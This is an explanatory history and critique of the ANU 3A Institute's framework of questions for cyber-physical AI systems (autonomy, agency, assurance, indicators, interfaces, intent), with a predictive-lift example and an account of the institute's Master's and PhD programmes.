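# The 3A Institute's questions about AI systems: autonomy, agency, assurance, indicators, interfaces and intent

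## 2017: why the institute began with autonomy, agency and assurance

The 3A Institute, or 3Ai, was a research and teaching institute at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. Its full name, the Autonomy, Agency and Assurance Innovation Institute, came from the three questions it began with. ANU founded it on 4 September 2017 with Data61, the data research arm of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, and turned it into the ANU School of Cybernetics in 2021. It focused on artificial intelligence (AI) that acts in the physical world, in self-driving cars, robots and smart buildings. Its staff thought that the people who build, buy and regulate such systems had no shared way of questioning them, and set out to develop one. By 2019 they had added three more themes: indicators, interfaces and intent.

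The founding director was Genevieve Bell, a cultural anthropologist. According to her ANU School of Cybernetics staff profile, *Distinguished Professor Genevieve Bell*, she took her doctorate at Stanford in 1998 and then spent 18 years in Silicon Valley, where she built up social science and design research at the chip maker Intel to help guide its products. She joined ANU as the first of five appointments under a scheme for entrepreneurial fellows. Soon afterwards, according to OpenGov Asia's *ANU announces 10-year plan to develop Artificial Intelligence capabilities*, the university announced a ten-year plan to expand engineering and computer science, and chose her to lead part of the expansion, including the new institute. The Vice-Chancellor, Brian Schmidt, said the work would need anthropology, economics, philosophy and public policy as much as engineering. In a blog post reprinted by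 ANU Emeritus Faculty (2017), Schmidt recalled that the university announced the institute on the night Bell lectured on her vision for technology at ANU. The first team was small. The university's project record, *Institute of Autonomy, Agency and Assurance Collaboration Start-Up Phase*, covers the period from the founding date to March 2019 and lists five people: Bell, Caitlin Bentley, Maia Gould, Rob Hanson and Kobi Leins.

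In its research repository, ANU described the institute's aim as building a new applied science for managing an economy that runs on data. The institute promised to produce "a suite of distinctive critical questions", a first cohort of scholars and a first wave of certified practitioners, who would use the questions.

The term "cyber-physical system" recurs throughout the institute's work. It means a system in which software senses and acts on the physical world. In *The Character of Future Indo-Pacific land forces*, a 2018 talk to an Australian Army audience, Bell described such systems as AI that gets off the computer screen and into physical objects, including smart lifts, vehicles and robots. *Autonomy, Agency and Assurance Innovation Institute (3A Institute)*, a profile by the industry and civil society body Partnership on AI, defines them more narrowly as autonomous systems "super-charged"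 by big data, connected devices and AI. That definition is awkward because it assumes the systems are autonomous, when the institute's first question was whether they are, and in what sense.

Cybernetics is the study of feedback and control in systems made up of machines, people and their environment. A thermostat, for example, measures the room's temperature, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in the 1940s. Bell's 2020 essay *Why we need a cybernetic future* contrasts the Macy conferences of 1946 to 1953, where anthropologists, mathematicians, psychologists and philosophers argued about such systems, with the Dartmouth project of 1956, which gave artificial intelligence its name. In her telling, the Dartmouth group had fewer voices and fewer questions because its members already knew they wanted a machine that could think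 like a human. The institute's launch announcement did not mention cybernetics. The ANU School of Cybernetics describes cybernetics as a framing that the institute's work led to.

### The steam engine and the railway

Bell draws on industrial history to argue for starting with questions. She told the Army that AI is "the steam engine for a railway we haven't built yet". She had already used the comparison in March 2018, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Public Sector* (Bell, 2018), when she told public servants in Canberra that people were talking about the engine and neglecting the trains, boats and machinery it would power. A railway also needs track, signals, timetables, law and a workforce, and most of the changes railways brought came from all of these working together, with little due to the engine alone.

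In the Army talk, Bell used the World Economic Forum's scheme of four industrial waves: mechanisation, electrification, computerisation and, now beginning, cyber-physical systems. She argued that mechanisation brought engineering, electrification brought electrical engineering, and computerisation brought computer science. Nobody had yet named the practitioners of the fourth wave, and Bell said she did not know where to find them, but she claimed to know what questions they would have to ask. At a business software conference that September, she added that the Forum's chart of the four waves showed tools and technologies but no people, according to Computerworld New Zealand's *What is it going to feel like when technology is making decisions*.

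Bell, Daniell and McLennan (2019), writing in the online magazine Policy Forum, gave the fullest explanation of why the institute chose questions over a code of practice or a set of technical standards. They argued that ten experts will define AI in ten ways, and that a single definition hides the different values and relationships that shape a system in use. Such systems also keep changing after installation, so whoever governs them has to keep asking questions and look beyond the problems already known. The possible questions are endless, so a short list of good ones is a useful place to start.

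The analogy supports one claim well: the effects of an AI component depend heavily on the system around it, so somebody has to understand that system. It gives weaker support to the claim that this person must belong to a new profession. Bell assumed that cyber-physical systems are a separate wave rather than a later stage of computerisation. She also assumed that new professions made the earlier waves safe, although laws, inspectors, insurers and courts helped too. Her own talks also don't consistently match each wave to one discipline. When Microsoft, KPMG and Macquarie Group joined as supporters in 2018, iTnews' *Microsoft, Macquarie Group and KPMG throw weight behind AI institute* quoted her list of the applied sciences of the past 150 years as engineering, management science and computer science. Management science has no wave in the Army version. At the launch, she had traced the engineering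 profession back to Paris at the time of the French Revolution, well over 150 years ago.

The history of railways also does not single out autonomy, agency and assurance as the questions to ask. Bell ended her March 2018 talk to the public servants with three different "critical" questions: how to measure success, where a robot sits on the organisation chart, and how to train the workforce. Six months after the founding, she was still trying out several sets of questions on audiences, and autonomy, agency and assurance were one of those sets. The case for using them depends on what people find when they apply them.

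### What each question covered

The sources for the launch wording are the university's announcement and a post by Tom Worthington, who heard Bell's lecture and wrote it up on his blog, the Higher Education Whisperer. Bell explained the themes at length to the Army in 2018, and she and her colleagues described them briefly in Policy Forum in August 2019. The School's page on the institute dates from after 2021 but presents its wording as the founding themes, so the last column of the table may well contain older text than the column before it.

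| Theme | Launch, 2017 (OpenGov Asia, Higher Education Whisperer) | Bell, 2018 | Bell and colleagues, 2019 | ANU School of Cybernetics, after 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | In what sense machines are autonomous; how people will feel when machines act and they do not | Whether the systems will really be autonomous; what limits they have and who sets them; when they must check in with a human | How far a system, or part of it, can decide without an operator or other constraints | Whether to make a system autonomous at all; degrees of autonomy; how autonomous differs from automated |
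| Agency | How much agency machines should have | How far a system can act without a rule set or a human in the loop; who writes the rules; who can switch it off | Whether it acts or exerts power for others; whether it bears responsibility; which laws and controls bind it | How far it should decide without human intervention; whether it may change its own behaviour; responsibility; who can override it |
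| Assurance | Risk, indemnity, privacy and trust; how to be sure of safety | Safety, security, trust, risk, liability, privacy, explicability, manageability, ethics | Safety, ethics, risk, security and policing; how to reassure people | How to assess and manage safety and security; how to reassure users and the public; whether the law is adequate |

Of the three terms, autonomy has the most stable core meaning. In 2018 Bell complained that the English word too quickly makes people think of conscious machines and killer robots, and she tried to present autonomy as a matter of degree instead. She told the Army audience that children under 18 are autonomous, but their parents want to know where they are at midnight and will not lend them the new car, while parents of a 20-year-old have different worries. How a vehicle is engineered depends on how autonomous it is. One that never checks in must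 carry all its software and its whole model of the world from the start. A vehicle that contacts its maker once a day, as she said Tesla's cars did, can carry less, but somebody has to secure the connection.

When Bell spoke to the public servants in March 2018, a self-driving car with a driver in the seat had just killed a pedestrian in Arizona. She warned that little was yet known about the crash, but she made the general point that a computer that needs human help may need it within microseconds, and people take far longer to turn their attention to a decision. A human in the loop can therefore be too slow to help. Asking whether a system has a human in the loop is a poor test of autonomy unless one also asks how much time the human gets, and none of the short published lists includes that second question.

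The School's version adds a different sort of question, whether people should make a system autonomous merely because they can. It also includes the question of how an autonomous system differs from an automated one, but does not answer it. Bell's examples suggest a possible distinction. A washing machine, which she counted as a simple case of an algorithm, runs through a sequence its designers fixed, while a system that senses its surroundings and learns from new data can do things nobody specified in advance.

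The definition of agency changed much more. In 2018 Bell defined it as how far an object can act without referring back to a rule set or a human, and she spent most of her time on the rules. These can be explicit or tacit, and they differ from place to place. Her example was the hook turn, a manoeuvre in central Melbourne in which a driver turns right across several lanes of traffic. A self-driving car must do it there but is not allowed to in Sydney. Bell then asked who sets the rules, who updates them and how often, and who gets to inspect them. Those questions are harder than programming the hook turn itself. She joked that nobody could teach it to a car from America because it is irrational, but a programmer can write down an odd rule as easily as a sensible one.

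She then considered a case where the rules are outside the car. Suppose a fire engine has to get through a crowded district and the emergency services want every vehicle off the road. Someone outside the vehicles needs the power to stop them, and someone has to decide who holds that power. The control is on the network, so inspecting only the car would miss it. The 2019 article deals with this in its first question, which is about the system's context and where its boundaries lie.

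By then the meaning of agency had changed. Bell and colleagues asked whether a system will act or exert power on behalf of others, which is the sense of the word in law and commerce, where an agent acts for a principal. Bell had raised the idea in 2018, but separately from agency. Near the end of the Army talk, she asked how the Army would write the tender for the successor to its Hawkei vehicle if the new one contained a strategy engine. Whose data had it been trained on, and whose strategic intent would it carry out? A buyer needs those answers whether the vehicle drives itself or only suggests a route.

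The School's page again leaves the sense of acting for others out of agency. Its leading question under that heading is to what degree a system should be able to decide without human intervention. Nearly the same wording appears under autonomy in the 2019 article, except that "should" was "will", so the question has changed from what a system will be able to do to what people ought to let it do. The School also asks whether a learning system may change its own behaviour, and who has access to the override.

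Assurance began as a list. At the launch Bell called it a broad term for risk, indemnity, privacy and trust, and by the Army talk it had nine items, ethics among them. What gives the list some unity is a question she put about the self-driving car: how do you know it's safe, and who decides how much risk is acceptable? To the software conference she asked for the moral equivalent of the L plate, the sign that Australian learner drivers put on their cars. (To the Army she used the same plate to illustrate a different theme, how a system signals what it is.)

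Bell was most specific about explanation. Some machine learning systems find patterns in data and act on them, and nobody can say afterwards how they reached a given result. Bell suggested that where officials must account for each decision, this may be a reason to forbid certain techniques outright. She wrongly treated deep learning as another name for unsupervised learning. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers, with or without labelled examples. Her argument still holds, because the networks are what make the results hard to explain, not the absence of labels. It also makes assurance a constraint on design, because a buyer who must be able to reconstruct a decision has to say so before anyone builds the system.

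The 2019 and School versions both refer to reassuring people, which is a weakness because the public can be reassured about a dangerous machine. A regulator or a hospital needs evidence that would have been different if the system were unsafe, and the published questions do not specify what would count as such evidence. The School does ask about mechanisms for assessing safety and whether existing laws are adequate. In 2019 the question about laws was under agency. Liability also moved, from assurance in Bell's 2018 version to agency in both later lists, where it appears as responsibility.

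### Worthington's objections

Worthington had doubts from the first evening. ANU's staff page *Tom Worthington* lists him as an honorary senior lecturer in computer science at the university and a past president of the Australian Computer Society. In his post in the Higher Education Whisperer, he wrote that machines had acted on their own for decades, that the law already treated companies as persons, and that autonomous weapons had existed for more than a hundred years. Agency seemed to him the same question as autonomy. He wrote that assurance was also familiar, because engineers had always had to work out how safe a thing should be and whether it was that safe, and he routinely set his ethics students that problem.

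There is considerable support for the charge of repetition in the institute's later texts. The Army talk uses the phrase "human in the loop" under autonomy and again in its definition of agency. Someone answering the questions on the School's page would write much the same thing under degrees of autonomy and under decisions without human intervention.

Yet Worthington's own example points to a difference between autonomy and agency. He cited the Commonwealth Bank, which was then accused over some 54,000 cash transactions made through its teller machines, and asked who was responsible, given that the bank is not a person and machines had handled the cash. The machines had hardly any autonomy in the sense that worried Bell, because they accepted banknotes by fixed rules. But they acted for the bank, and the dispute was about who was responsible for what they did. Under the 2019 wording, the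 case is almost entirely about agency.

The robot vacuum cleaner is the opposite case. It has a fair degree of autonomy, since it finds its own way around the house, and few people find that troubling. Then, as Bell told the public servants, the chief executive of the company behind the Roomba said that its machines had been mapping customers' homes. A machine bought to clean was also surveying the home for somebody else. Measuring how independently it moves would not have revealed this.

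It is useful to distinguish what a system does unaided from what people permit it to do, and for whom. The institute had the elements of this distinction by 2019 but did not apply it consistently. Two assessors working from different versions of the questions could therefore file the same fact under different headings, or each leave out whose interests the system serves because their version of agency did not include it. A sensible way to use the themes is to fix the meanings first, with autonomy referring to the degree of unaided action and agency to permission, override and the party on whose behalf the system acts.

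Worthington was largely right about novelty, and the institute's staff came close to saying so. Bell and colleagues wrote that "None of this is new", referring to the messiness of policy problems, and credited Wiener with applying feedback to society in 1950. Worthington, in turn, accepted that AI makes assurance harder. One reason, given on the School's page, is that designers in one place build systems that then run in other countries with access to new data, so a safety judgement made at the start may not hold later. Old questions can still be the right ones to ask, and an engineer who has never asked who can override a machine benefits from the prompt. But ANU had promised distinctive questions and a new applied science. To deliver that, the institute needed methods for answering the questions, and in 2017 it had not yet published any.

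## 2018 to 2021: indicators, interfaces and intent are added

The list of questions grew in stages. In March 2018 Bell had asked how to measure success, but as part of a separate set of questions. At the business software conference that September, she raised measurement together with rules and safety. Computerworld New Zealand reported that she asked how anyone should measure autonomous vehicles and robots, and whether productivity and efficiency were the right measures for new technology. By October 2018 she was presenting five questions: the original three, one on metrics and one on interfaces.

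An undated post by cabe, who writes for the electronics community element14, seems to have been written while the list was changing. In it, the institute says it began with the three A's and has since been exploring two more, but cabe then lists three: indicators, interfaces and intent. The institute also said of its list, "we expect that to change again!"

In August 2019, Bell and colleagues published seven questions in Policy Forum. The first was about the context in which a system operates and how to determine its boundaries. The next five were about autonomy, agency, assurance, indicators and interfaces. The last was about purpose, which they called the system's most important aspect. Bell (2019) wrote in *Reflecting on 2 years of the 3A Institute* that the institute had started to set out its intellectual framework over the previous 12 months, which fits these dates.

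Bell (2020) presented six questions in an October TED talk, *6 big ethical questions about the future of AI*. Purpose had become intent, and context was no longer on the list. According to Video Highlight's machine-made summary of the talk, Bell still discussed the boundaries of AI systems, but separately, when talking about the Macy conferences on cybernetics. The ANU School of Cybernetics later kept the same six questions, and it too expects to add more.

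Dropping context was a mistake, since Bell's fire engine example had already shown how much depends on where an assessor draws the boundary.

### The reasons for the additions

Indicators are the measures used to judge whether a system is working well. Bell's main complaint is that for 200 years people have judged technology by whether it makes them more efficient or productive. In Seriously Social's *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 podcast interview, she said that efficiency and productivity are values people have imposed on their systems, not universal or even technical truths.

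She illustrated this with the early steam engine. Thomas Newcomen's engine pumped water out of mines. Bell explained in UX Podcast's *Digital anthropology* that it had coal and water nearby and did not need to save energy. Later engines powered railways and polluted cities. Bell thinks if somebody had asked James Watt and the railway builders early on about fuel and smoke, the air in many cities might have been cleaner by 1900.

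Cornwall mined tin and copper and had to bring its coal in by sea, although Bell told Seriously Social that the engine suited a coal mine there. Fuel was expensive in Cornwall, which is why Watt's more efficient engine sold well. Mine owners measured fuel because they paid for it, but they did not pay for the smoke. The example therefore supports a narrower claim than Bell's: people tend to measure the burdens they bear themselves and ignore those that fall on others.

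The School wants measures of success to include safety, sustainability and responsibility. Bell explains these three with the fish traps at Brewarrina in New South Wales, a series of stone pens that Aboriginal people built along more than a kilometre of the Barwon River. The traps caught enough fish to feed the people who gathered there and let the rest go. A manager who judged the traps by the daily catch would have wanted to take every fish. Bell told Seriously Social that the traps were 40,000 years old, but on UX Podcast she gave a range of 4,000 to 40,000 years and said that archaeologists argue about their age.

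Interfaces are how people and a system interact. The School points out that in the twentieth century people used computers through keyboards and screens. A delivery robot or a driverless bus may have neither. Passwords don't suit these machines either, because most people who encounter one are passers-by without an account.

People also need to know that they are dealing with an AI system. Bell told the software conference that self-driving cars in California had bumper stickers announcing that they were autonomous. Other drivers who see the sticker know what the car is but not how it will behave, so disclosure is only a minimum requirement. In *Shaping the Future of AI Before it Reshapes Us* (2020), an interview in the software company Nutanix's magazine, Bell illustrated this problem with a sign at an urban train crossing that reads "Traffic signals may vary". Drivers who are used to timing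 the lights in their heads may be surprised by the irregular cycle, and the sign may only confuse them further. Bell and colleagues also asked how interaction might change the system itself, which matters when a system learns from its users.

Intent concerns why a system exists and whom it serves. The School also asks about the power relationship between the people who commission a system, those who design and build it, and those it affects. Changing the word from "purpose" to "intent" shifts attention from the machine to these people. On UX Podcast, Bell said she asks what world a system is creating, and for whom. She then presses designers to describe the user they have in mind, who often has characteristics that much of the world does not share.

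The School asks about implicit as well as explicit intent, and one of Bell's stories suggests why that is hard. A colleague at an Australian scientific organisation told her that its 40-year collection of fish photographs was biased. The photographers, often graduate students, had gone into the sea only by day and in fair weather, so the collection had too few photographs taken at night or in storms. No one had meant to leave these out. An assessor would have found the gap by looking at the photographs and how they were taken, but asking the owners about their intent would probably have revealed nothing.

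The School calls intent the last set of questions "but in some ways the first". Intent was among the last to be added, but several of the other sets depend on it. An owner cannot choose a good indicator without knowing what the system should achieve, and no one can judge whether a system acts properly on behalf of others without knowing who those others are. Starting with intent also makes it easier to decide against building the system. Bell told Nutanix that designers should think about what to build, and even whether to build it, before they think about how.

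### The lift without buttons

Bell often explains AI with lifts. She told Seriously Social that one reason is that science fiction has no strong tradition of killer lifts, so the example does not call up the usual fears. (She made an exception for Douglas Adams, whose *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* has a lift that sulks in the basement.)

Some high-rise buildings have lift buttons in the lobby but none inside the lifts. Bell says that pressing the button no longer calls the lift directly. The system tracks how everyone in the building behaves over time, learns that people go out for coffee at 11:30, and has lifts waiting before anyone presses a button. Her example in the TED talk was the lifts at 1 Bligh Street in Sydney. According to *AI is Already Here*, another summary of that talk, these lifts move into position in advance to save energy.

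This account conflates several functions that a building could have separately. When people choose a floor in the lobby, ordinary scheduling software can group those going to the same floors without learning from past data. Predicting the coffee rush does require past data, but a count of calls by floor and time of day would be enough, so the lift need not track individuals. Whether it does depends on the installation, for instance on whether staff must tap an identity pass to call it.

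The middle column of the table below gives what Bell says, and the right-hand column adds points a building manager would also need to settle.

| Theme | What Bell says | Further points for a building manager |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The lift is partly autonomous and moves before anyone presses a button | Whether it keeps updating its predictions, and what it does on a public holiday when they are wrong |
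| Agency | It can go up and down, but nobody expects it to go to the pub; AI systems need controls and limits | Whether it acts for the landlord, who pays for the electricity, or for the tenants |
| Assurance | Her general list for AI systems, including safety, security, trust, liability and ethics | Whether anyone inspects the software as well as the brakes and doors; who can see records of when people leave |
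| Interfaces | People have a physical habit of pressing buttons and expect to find them | How a blind visitor chooses a floor; how someone inside the lift changes their mind |
| Indicators | Saving energy and getting people to their floors quickly could each count as success | Whose waiting time to count, and whether to use the average or the longest wait |
| Intent | The lift saves energy and improves the flow of people; she asks of any system who decided on its purpose | Whether the tenants had any say, and whether the landlord wants the movement data for something else |

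The missing question about context affects several of these rows. If the system is only the lift and its motor, the main concern is mechanical safety. If it also includes the identity passes and the company that stores the data, the manager has to consider privacy too.

The choice of indicator can decide whether the lift counts as a success at all. The following figures are invented. Suppose that 100 people use the lift each morning, and that each of them waits 40 seconds. The landlord then installs predictive software. Afterwards 95 people wait 28 seconds, while five wheelchair users wait 90 seconds, perhaps because they need an emptier lift and the software keeps the lifts full. The new mean is:

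(95 × 28 + 5 × 90) ÷ 100 = 31.1 seconds

The mean wait has fallen by 22 per cent, and 95 per cent of people now wait less than 30 seconds. But the five wheelchair users wait more than twice as long as before, and the longest wait in the building has risen from 40 seconds to 90.

The 95 save 12 seconds each, or 1,140 in total, and the five wheelchair users lose 50 seconds each, or 250 in total. The change is a net loss only if a second of a wheelchair user's time counts for more than about 4.6 times as much as a second of anybody else's. But whether the software succeeds also depends on what the landlord wants. A landlord who wants to move most of the staff quickly will be pleased with it, while one who wants everyone to be able to use the building on similar terms will consider it a failure.

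The School also asks how the choice of metrics might change a system's intent, and the same figures show how it could. Suppose the landlord wanted a lift that served everyone well but told the supplier to minimise the mean wait. The software would keep making five people wait longer whenever that saved enough time for the other 95. The landlord would end up with a lift designed for the majority without having chosen one.

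### What the list leaves open

A landlord who worked through the six questions would have a good chance of discovering the problem affecting wheelchair users, but would not learn what to do about it. The questions include no threshold for judging whether a 60-second wait is acceptable, and no order of priority for cases where energy, speed and access conflict. They also don't specify what counts as good evidence, which might be the supplier's simulation, a week of records or a year of them. And they don't name the person who must answer, so the landlord, the supplier and the building manager can each leave a question to the others.

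The institute presented this openness as part of its method, which was to frame questions before solving problems. Bell said in 2018 that she did not have the answers. The lift example supports this approach up to a point. An engineer who starts by reducing the mean wait may succeed and still make the building worse for the people who most need the lift.

Good questions can also show that a reassuring answer is vague. Bell told Nutanix that when people promise to keep a human in the loop as a failsafe, she wonders which human and which loop they mean. She added that even a trained expert watching a radar screen has trouble concentrating for more than 20 minutes. Someone still has to decide how long a shift should be and how to check that the person on duty is paying attention.

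The questions are less useful without someone like Bell to press for details. *Six ethical questions to ask when designing AI* (James, 2024) presents all six, with a video of Bell's talk, as guidance for charities and similar organisations. For agency, James asks whether a system has "control and limitations". A charity could truthfully answer yes for almost any product and learn nothing.

The institute also separated framing questions too sharply from answering them. In the lift example, the landlord may not think to ask about wheelchair users until someone breaks down the waiting times by group. The first answers often lead people to a better question, so a method for getting answers would have improved the questions too.

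The more recent *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts AI agents, software that carries out tasks such as online research, into five levels according to the user's role (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer). To find an agent's level, a tester first has it attempt a set of tasks alone, then gives it increasing help until it reaches a chosen pass mark. The paper also proposes certificates in which an outside body would state the highest level at which an agent may operate.

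Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, offer a broader method for outside assessors. It has a matrix showing who is responsible for what at each stage, interview questions for each group, a second matrix for rating the system and the work behind it against best practice, and a template for a report with recommendations. They tried the method on a document-tagging tool at a large company and a housing assistance tool at a public agency, and interviewed six experts. They describe the results as early evidence and want larger and longer studies.

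The five levels give a definite answer about autonomy, but they cover only the user's role, so they would not help with the lift's waiting times. Another weakness is that the test's pass mark alone does not show whether an agent needs help because its designers told it to consult the user or because it cannot do the task. Kim and colleagues come closer to supplying what the institute's list lacks. Their assessors would interview the people who use and run the lift, and would have to establish who was responsible for the decision to minimise the mean waiting time. But assessors can rate a system only against standards that somebody has already chosen, and here the researchers chose them.

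## 2018 to 2026: the questions in teaching and research

The institute planned to spend three years on case studies before offering a Master's degree. At the beginning of 2018 Bell brought the degree forward. According to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *How do you teach a new branch of engineering into existence?* (2020), she expected the world to have changed significantly by 2021, and thought organisations immediately needed people trained in safer ways of designing AI. The staff would work out the new subject with their students and revise the curriculum as they went. But the first students would start before the institute had done the case studies that could have shown them how to use its questions.

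In *Building a new branch of engineering*, Katherine Daniell, who led the institute's research, compared ways of combining disciplines to a salad, a soup and a cake. The ingredients of a salad stay recognisable and some of those in a soup disappear, but nobody can turn a cake back into its ingredients. She thought the teaching staff, who drew on fields from anthropology to physics, were still at the salad or soup stage, and that the students would make the cake by connecting what they learned. She added that nobody yet knew whether the result would be a radical departure or "just another turn of system science".

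Tom Worthington, who had doubted the novelty of the first three questions, was wary of this plan too. In the Higher Education Whisperer (2019) he wrote that people rarely try to invent a discipline while teaching it, and succeed even more rarely. He suggested that the students research earlier attempts. One was environmental studies at Griffith University in Queensland, where the first chairman in the 1970s had to start by working out what the field was. Griffith was still teaching it in 2019, so the approach can work. His other example was the Bauhaus, the German design school, which suffered from internal conflict and outside pressure.

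The institute advertised its Master of Applied Cybernetics on social media. Microsoft's *3A Institute charts path to responsible, ethical AI at scale* reports that 173 people applied and the institute chose 16. Microsoft, KPMG and Macquarie Bank paid for scholarships and suggested ideas for the students to explore. Classes ran from February to November 2019, and in early 2020 each student did a final project with an industry or research partner. One of the students, Olivia Reeves, had regulated medical devices for the Australian government and had come to think that traditional frameworks did not suit new technologies. Another, Hrishikesh Desai, focused his final project on leadership in organisations that develop AI.

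### The courses

Students began with two courses. In Question Framing, they practised working out what to ask about a system before trying to solve a problem with it. In Build, they made small cyber-physical systems. They also analysed cases from industry.

Reeves worked with a theoretical chemist, a computer science teacher and a psychologist on Cognitive Cubes, a set of building blocks containing sensors. A player uses the blocks to solve a logic problem, and the system chooses the next problem based on how the player approached it. The group described the cubes as a platform that "helps people to learn and learns about people". A school considering buying them would want to know who else sees what the system learns about its pupils, which is a question about agency as well as privacy.

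Bell told Microsoft she knew the teaching was working when a group studying Cayla, a talking doll, had it X-rayed to see what was inside. To find out who receives a child's words after the doll picks them up, the students would also have to study its network connection and the maker's contracts.

In 2020 the institute published a series of "homework" posts for people who wanted to follow the degree from home, beginning with the ANU School of Cybernetics' *A taste of life as a 3Ai Masters student* (2020). The posts sample the readings and exercises from each fortnight of the first semester. The table lists these beside the closest of the institute's questions, including its 2019 question about context.

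| Fortnight | Subject | Some of what students did | Closest question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Storytelling and context | Compared two versions of a chatbot that plays a psychologist | Context; intent |
| 2 | Taking systems apart | Questioned the accuracy of temperature and air quality readings | Assurance |
| 3 | Data and sensors | Studied data and the sensors that collect it | Indicators |
| 4 | Algorithms and machine learning | Designed software agents to play noughts and crosses | Autonomy; agency |
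| 5 | Networks and systems | Looked for system boundaries; agreed on a measure of success for the agents | Context; indicators |
| 6 | Cyber-physical systems and cybernetics | Connected a small controller to a home network and looked for security weaknesses | Assurance |

The semester matched the six themes only loosely. It followed the parts of a system, from data to algorithms to networks, and no fortnight was named after a theme. Interfaces had no fortnight of their own, although students would have met the subject through the chatbots. Context was absent from Bell's 2020 list, but students spent the first fortnight on it and returned to it in the fifth.

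The exercise on agents introduced a third meaning of a word the institute already used in two ways. According to the ANU School of Cybernetics, students read a standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which loosely defines an agent as "something that perceives and acts". A noughts-and-crosses program fits this definition because it reads the board and makes a move. But it doesn't act on anyone's behalf, as a teller machine acts for a bank when it accepts cash. A student could build a good agent in the laboratory without getting any practice in asking whom a system acts for.

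The exercise on success came closest to using one of the six questions directly. According to the ANU School of Cybernetics, each group had to define a metric for its agent and use it to guide the design. Suppose one group counts games without a loss and another counts wins against beginners. The first group will want an agent that plays safely, while the second may prefer one that sets traps, even if a careful opponent could exploit them. Neither metric would help a parent who wants a game a six-year-old will enjoy.

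The six themes probably played a larger part in the second semester. In its 2023 outline for the course that followed Question Framing, ANU required students to describe and explain a cyber-physical system, from design to decommissioning, "using the abstractions in the 3AI framework". A group study of such a system counted for half the marks. The outline does not list the abstractions, so they may have included more than the six themes. The course readings include a ProPublica investigation of the touch-screen steering that the US Navy installed on its ships, and of a crash in which ten sailors died. This is a much better case for teaching interfaces than a lift without buttons, because people were hurt.

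The institute also turned some of the material into short courses, starting with Thinking Beyond AI, and tried them out in large Australian companies while the first Master's was still running. A later exercise, in the ANU School of Cybernetics' *AI as a system*, is about the Tea Strainer, a fictional council headquarters inside an old flour factory. Groups study written descriptions, pictures and sounds from the building, and list all the agents, agendas, processes, infrastructure and data they can find. An agenda is close to an intent, but the rest of the list differs from the institute's questions. Participants observe what is there before they judge it, which beginners may find easier than starting with whether a building is autonomous.

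### What students made of the questions

The *Question Framing Portfolio* is by a student who took the course during the COVID-19 pandemic. The student completed six tasks and chose the three most fulfilling.

The first is a 1,000-word essay for the general public on smart toilets in public places. The toilets can flush without being touched, help staff monitor hygiene and perhaps detect diseases early. The student traced how toilets became smart, studied their components, and searched research and patents for possible future uses. The essay's main message is that a change of intent can turn any good technology into a surveillance tool.

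Intent is therefore the main theme, and the concern about private data belongs to assurance. The student's summary leaves out the other four questions: how a visitor would know that the toilet was collecting data (interfaces), whether the visitor could refuse (agency), how far the toilet acts on its own findings (autonomy), and how its owner would measure success (indicators). The warning about intent is sound, but what a toilet can reveal also depends on its sensors. A toilet that only counts flushes cannot diagnose anyone, whatever its owner later decides to do with the data, so an owner who worries about future misuse can choose a simpler sensor now.

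For the second task, the student and a teammate imagined Moonlight Tales, a network of cushions that tells stories to the people sitting on them. Sensors in the cushions, including heartbeat sensors, collect data about the surroundings and the audience, and machine learning tailors the story. The pair wanted to bring people together in person and revive a storytelling tradition the student had known as a child. They examined existing smart cushions and considered what could go wrong if many people used Moonlight Tales or if somebody changed its purpose after release.

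This project addresses intent, interfaces and assurance. The cushion is the interface, and the pair made some of the sensors visible to see whether people would start asking about the data. The description has much less on autonomy and agency, such as who may change the stories or switch off the heartbeat sensor. It also gives no indicator for the aim of bringing people together. If the system were built without one, a designer who used the heartbeat data to measure success might end up with exciting stories that leave nobody time to talk.

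The third piece is a map of the institute. The group began with the staff, students, founders, sponsors, events and research, and soon had too much to fit on a map. Mikaela, a member of the institute's community, introduced them to an Aboriginal way of describing a system through kinship, using the shape of a hand. They also made an organisational chart, but the student thought the hand captured the complexity better and more simply. The task was mostly about context, because the group had to decide where the system ended and what the map was for. The group touched on intent through the institute's shared vision. The other five themes hardly appear, although mapping the sponsors could have led the group to ask whom the institute acted for.

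Eryk Salvaggio, another student, paid more attention to measurement. In Cybernetic Forests' *finding stories in Sensors* he asked how sensors shape what people measure, and how people can make sure they act on the metrics they meant to measure. He had written Python programs for air quality sensors, light meters and other devices. In Cybernetic Forests' *What is applied cybernetics?* he wrote that the degree called on students to develop "critical question frameworks". If students were developing their own frameworks, that would help explain why their work does not follow the institute's list. A good portfolio would then be better evidence of a habit of asking questions than of using these six in particular.

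### Research on the questions

The institute meant to test its questions as well as teach them. Bell and colleagues wrote in Policy Forum in 2019 that it was developing research to test and revise them. That November, Bell reported that staff were doing qualitative research with partners on new cyber-physical systems, but she gave no findings. She also said staff were starting work on professional standards.

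A PhD programme began on 27 July 2020 with five candidates, all from the first Master's cohort. According to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *The 3Ai PhD sculpting a landscape of practice* (2020), they would spend the first year on the history and methods of several fields and on a framework "currently being developed at 3Ai". They would then apply what they had learned with partners outside the institute. The framework was therefore still unfinished nearly three years after the institute's launch, and the candidates were going to help build it as well as apply it.

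The programme was meant to take three years. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *First Cybernetics PhD Graduates* (2026) announced the first graduates, Ned and Lorenn, in January. Neither was among the original five. Ned did part of his research at Google, where his projects influenced how people develop speech and language technology and set policy for it. He has since moved to Cornell University to work on human-AI interaction and governance. Research of this kind can take the School's approach into companies that build AI. Testing whether the six questions improve what those companies build would require comparing designs made with and without them.

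Staff used the early evaluation to change the course during the year. Students in the first cohort recorded video diaries, answered surveys and discussed the course in workshops. Half the cohort wanted to go on to a PhD, which surprised the staff. In 2020 the degree made the shortlist for a national higher education award, in the category of learning experience. This is evidence that the course was rewarding and that some students wanted more of it, but not that its questions made any machine safer.

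The institute often described the degree as an experiment, meaning a prototype that staff kept revising, not a controlled comparison. The ANU School of Cybernetics' call for applicants, *2021* (2020), described the cohorts of 2019 to 2021 as three experimental rounds and said that the institute would stabilise the programme in 2022. Even if graduates design safer systems, it will be hard to credit the questions, because the institute also selected its students carefully, mixed their professions and taught them full-time for most of a year.

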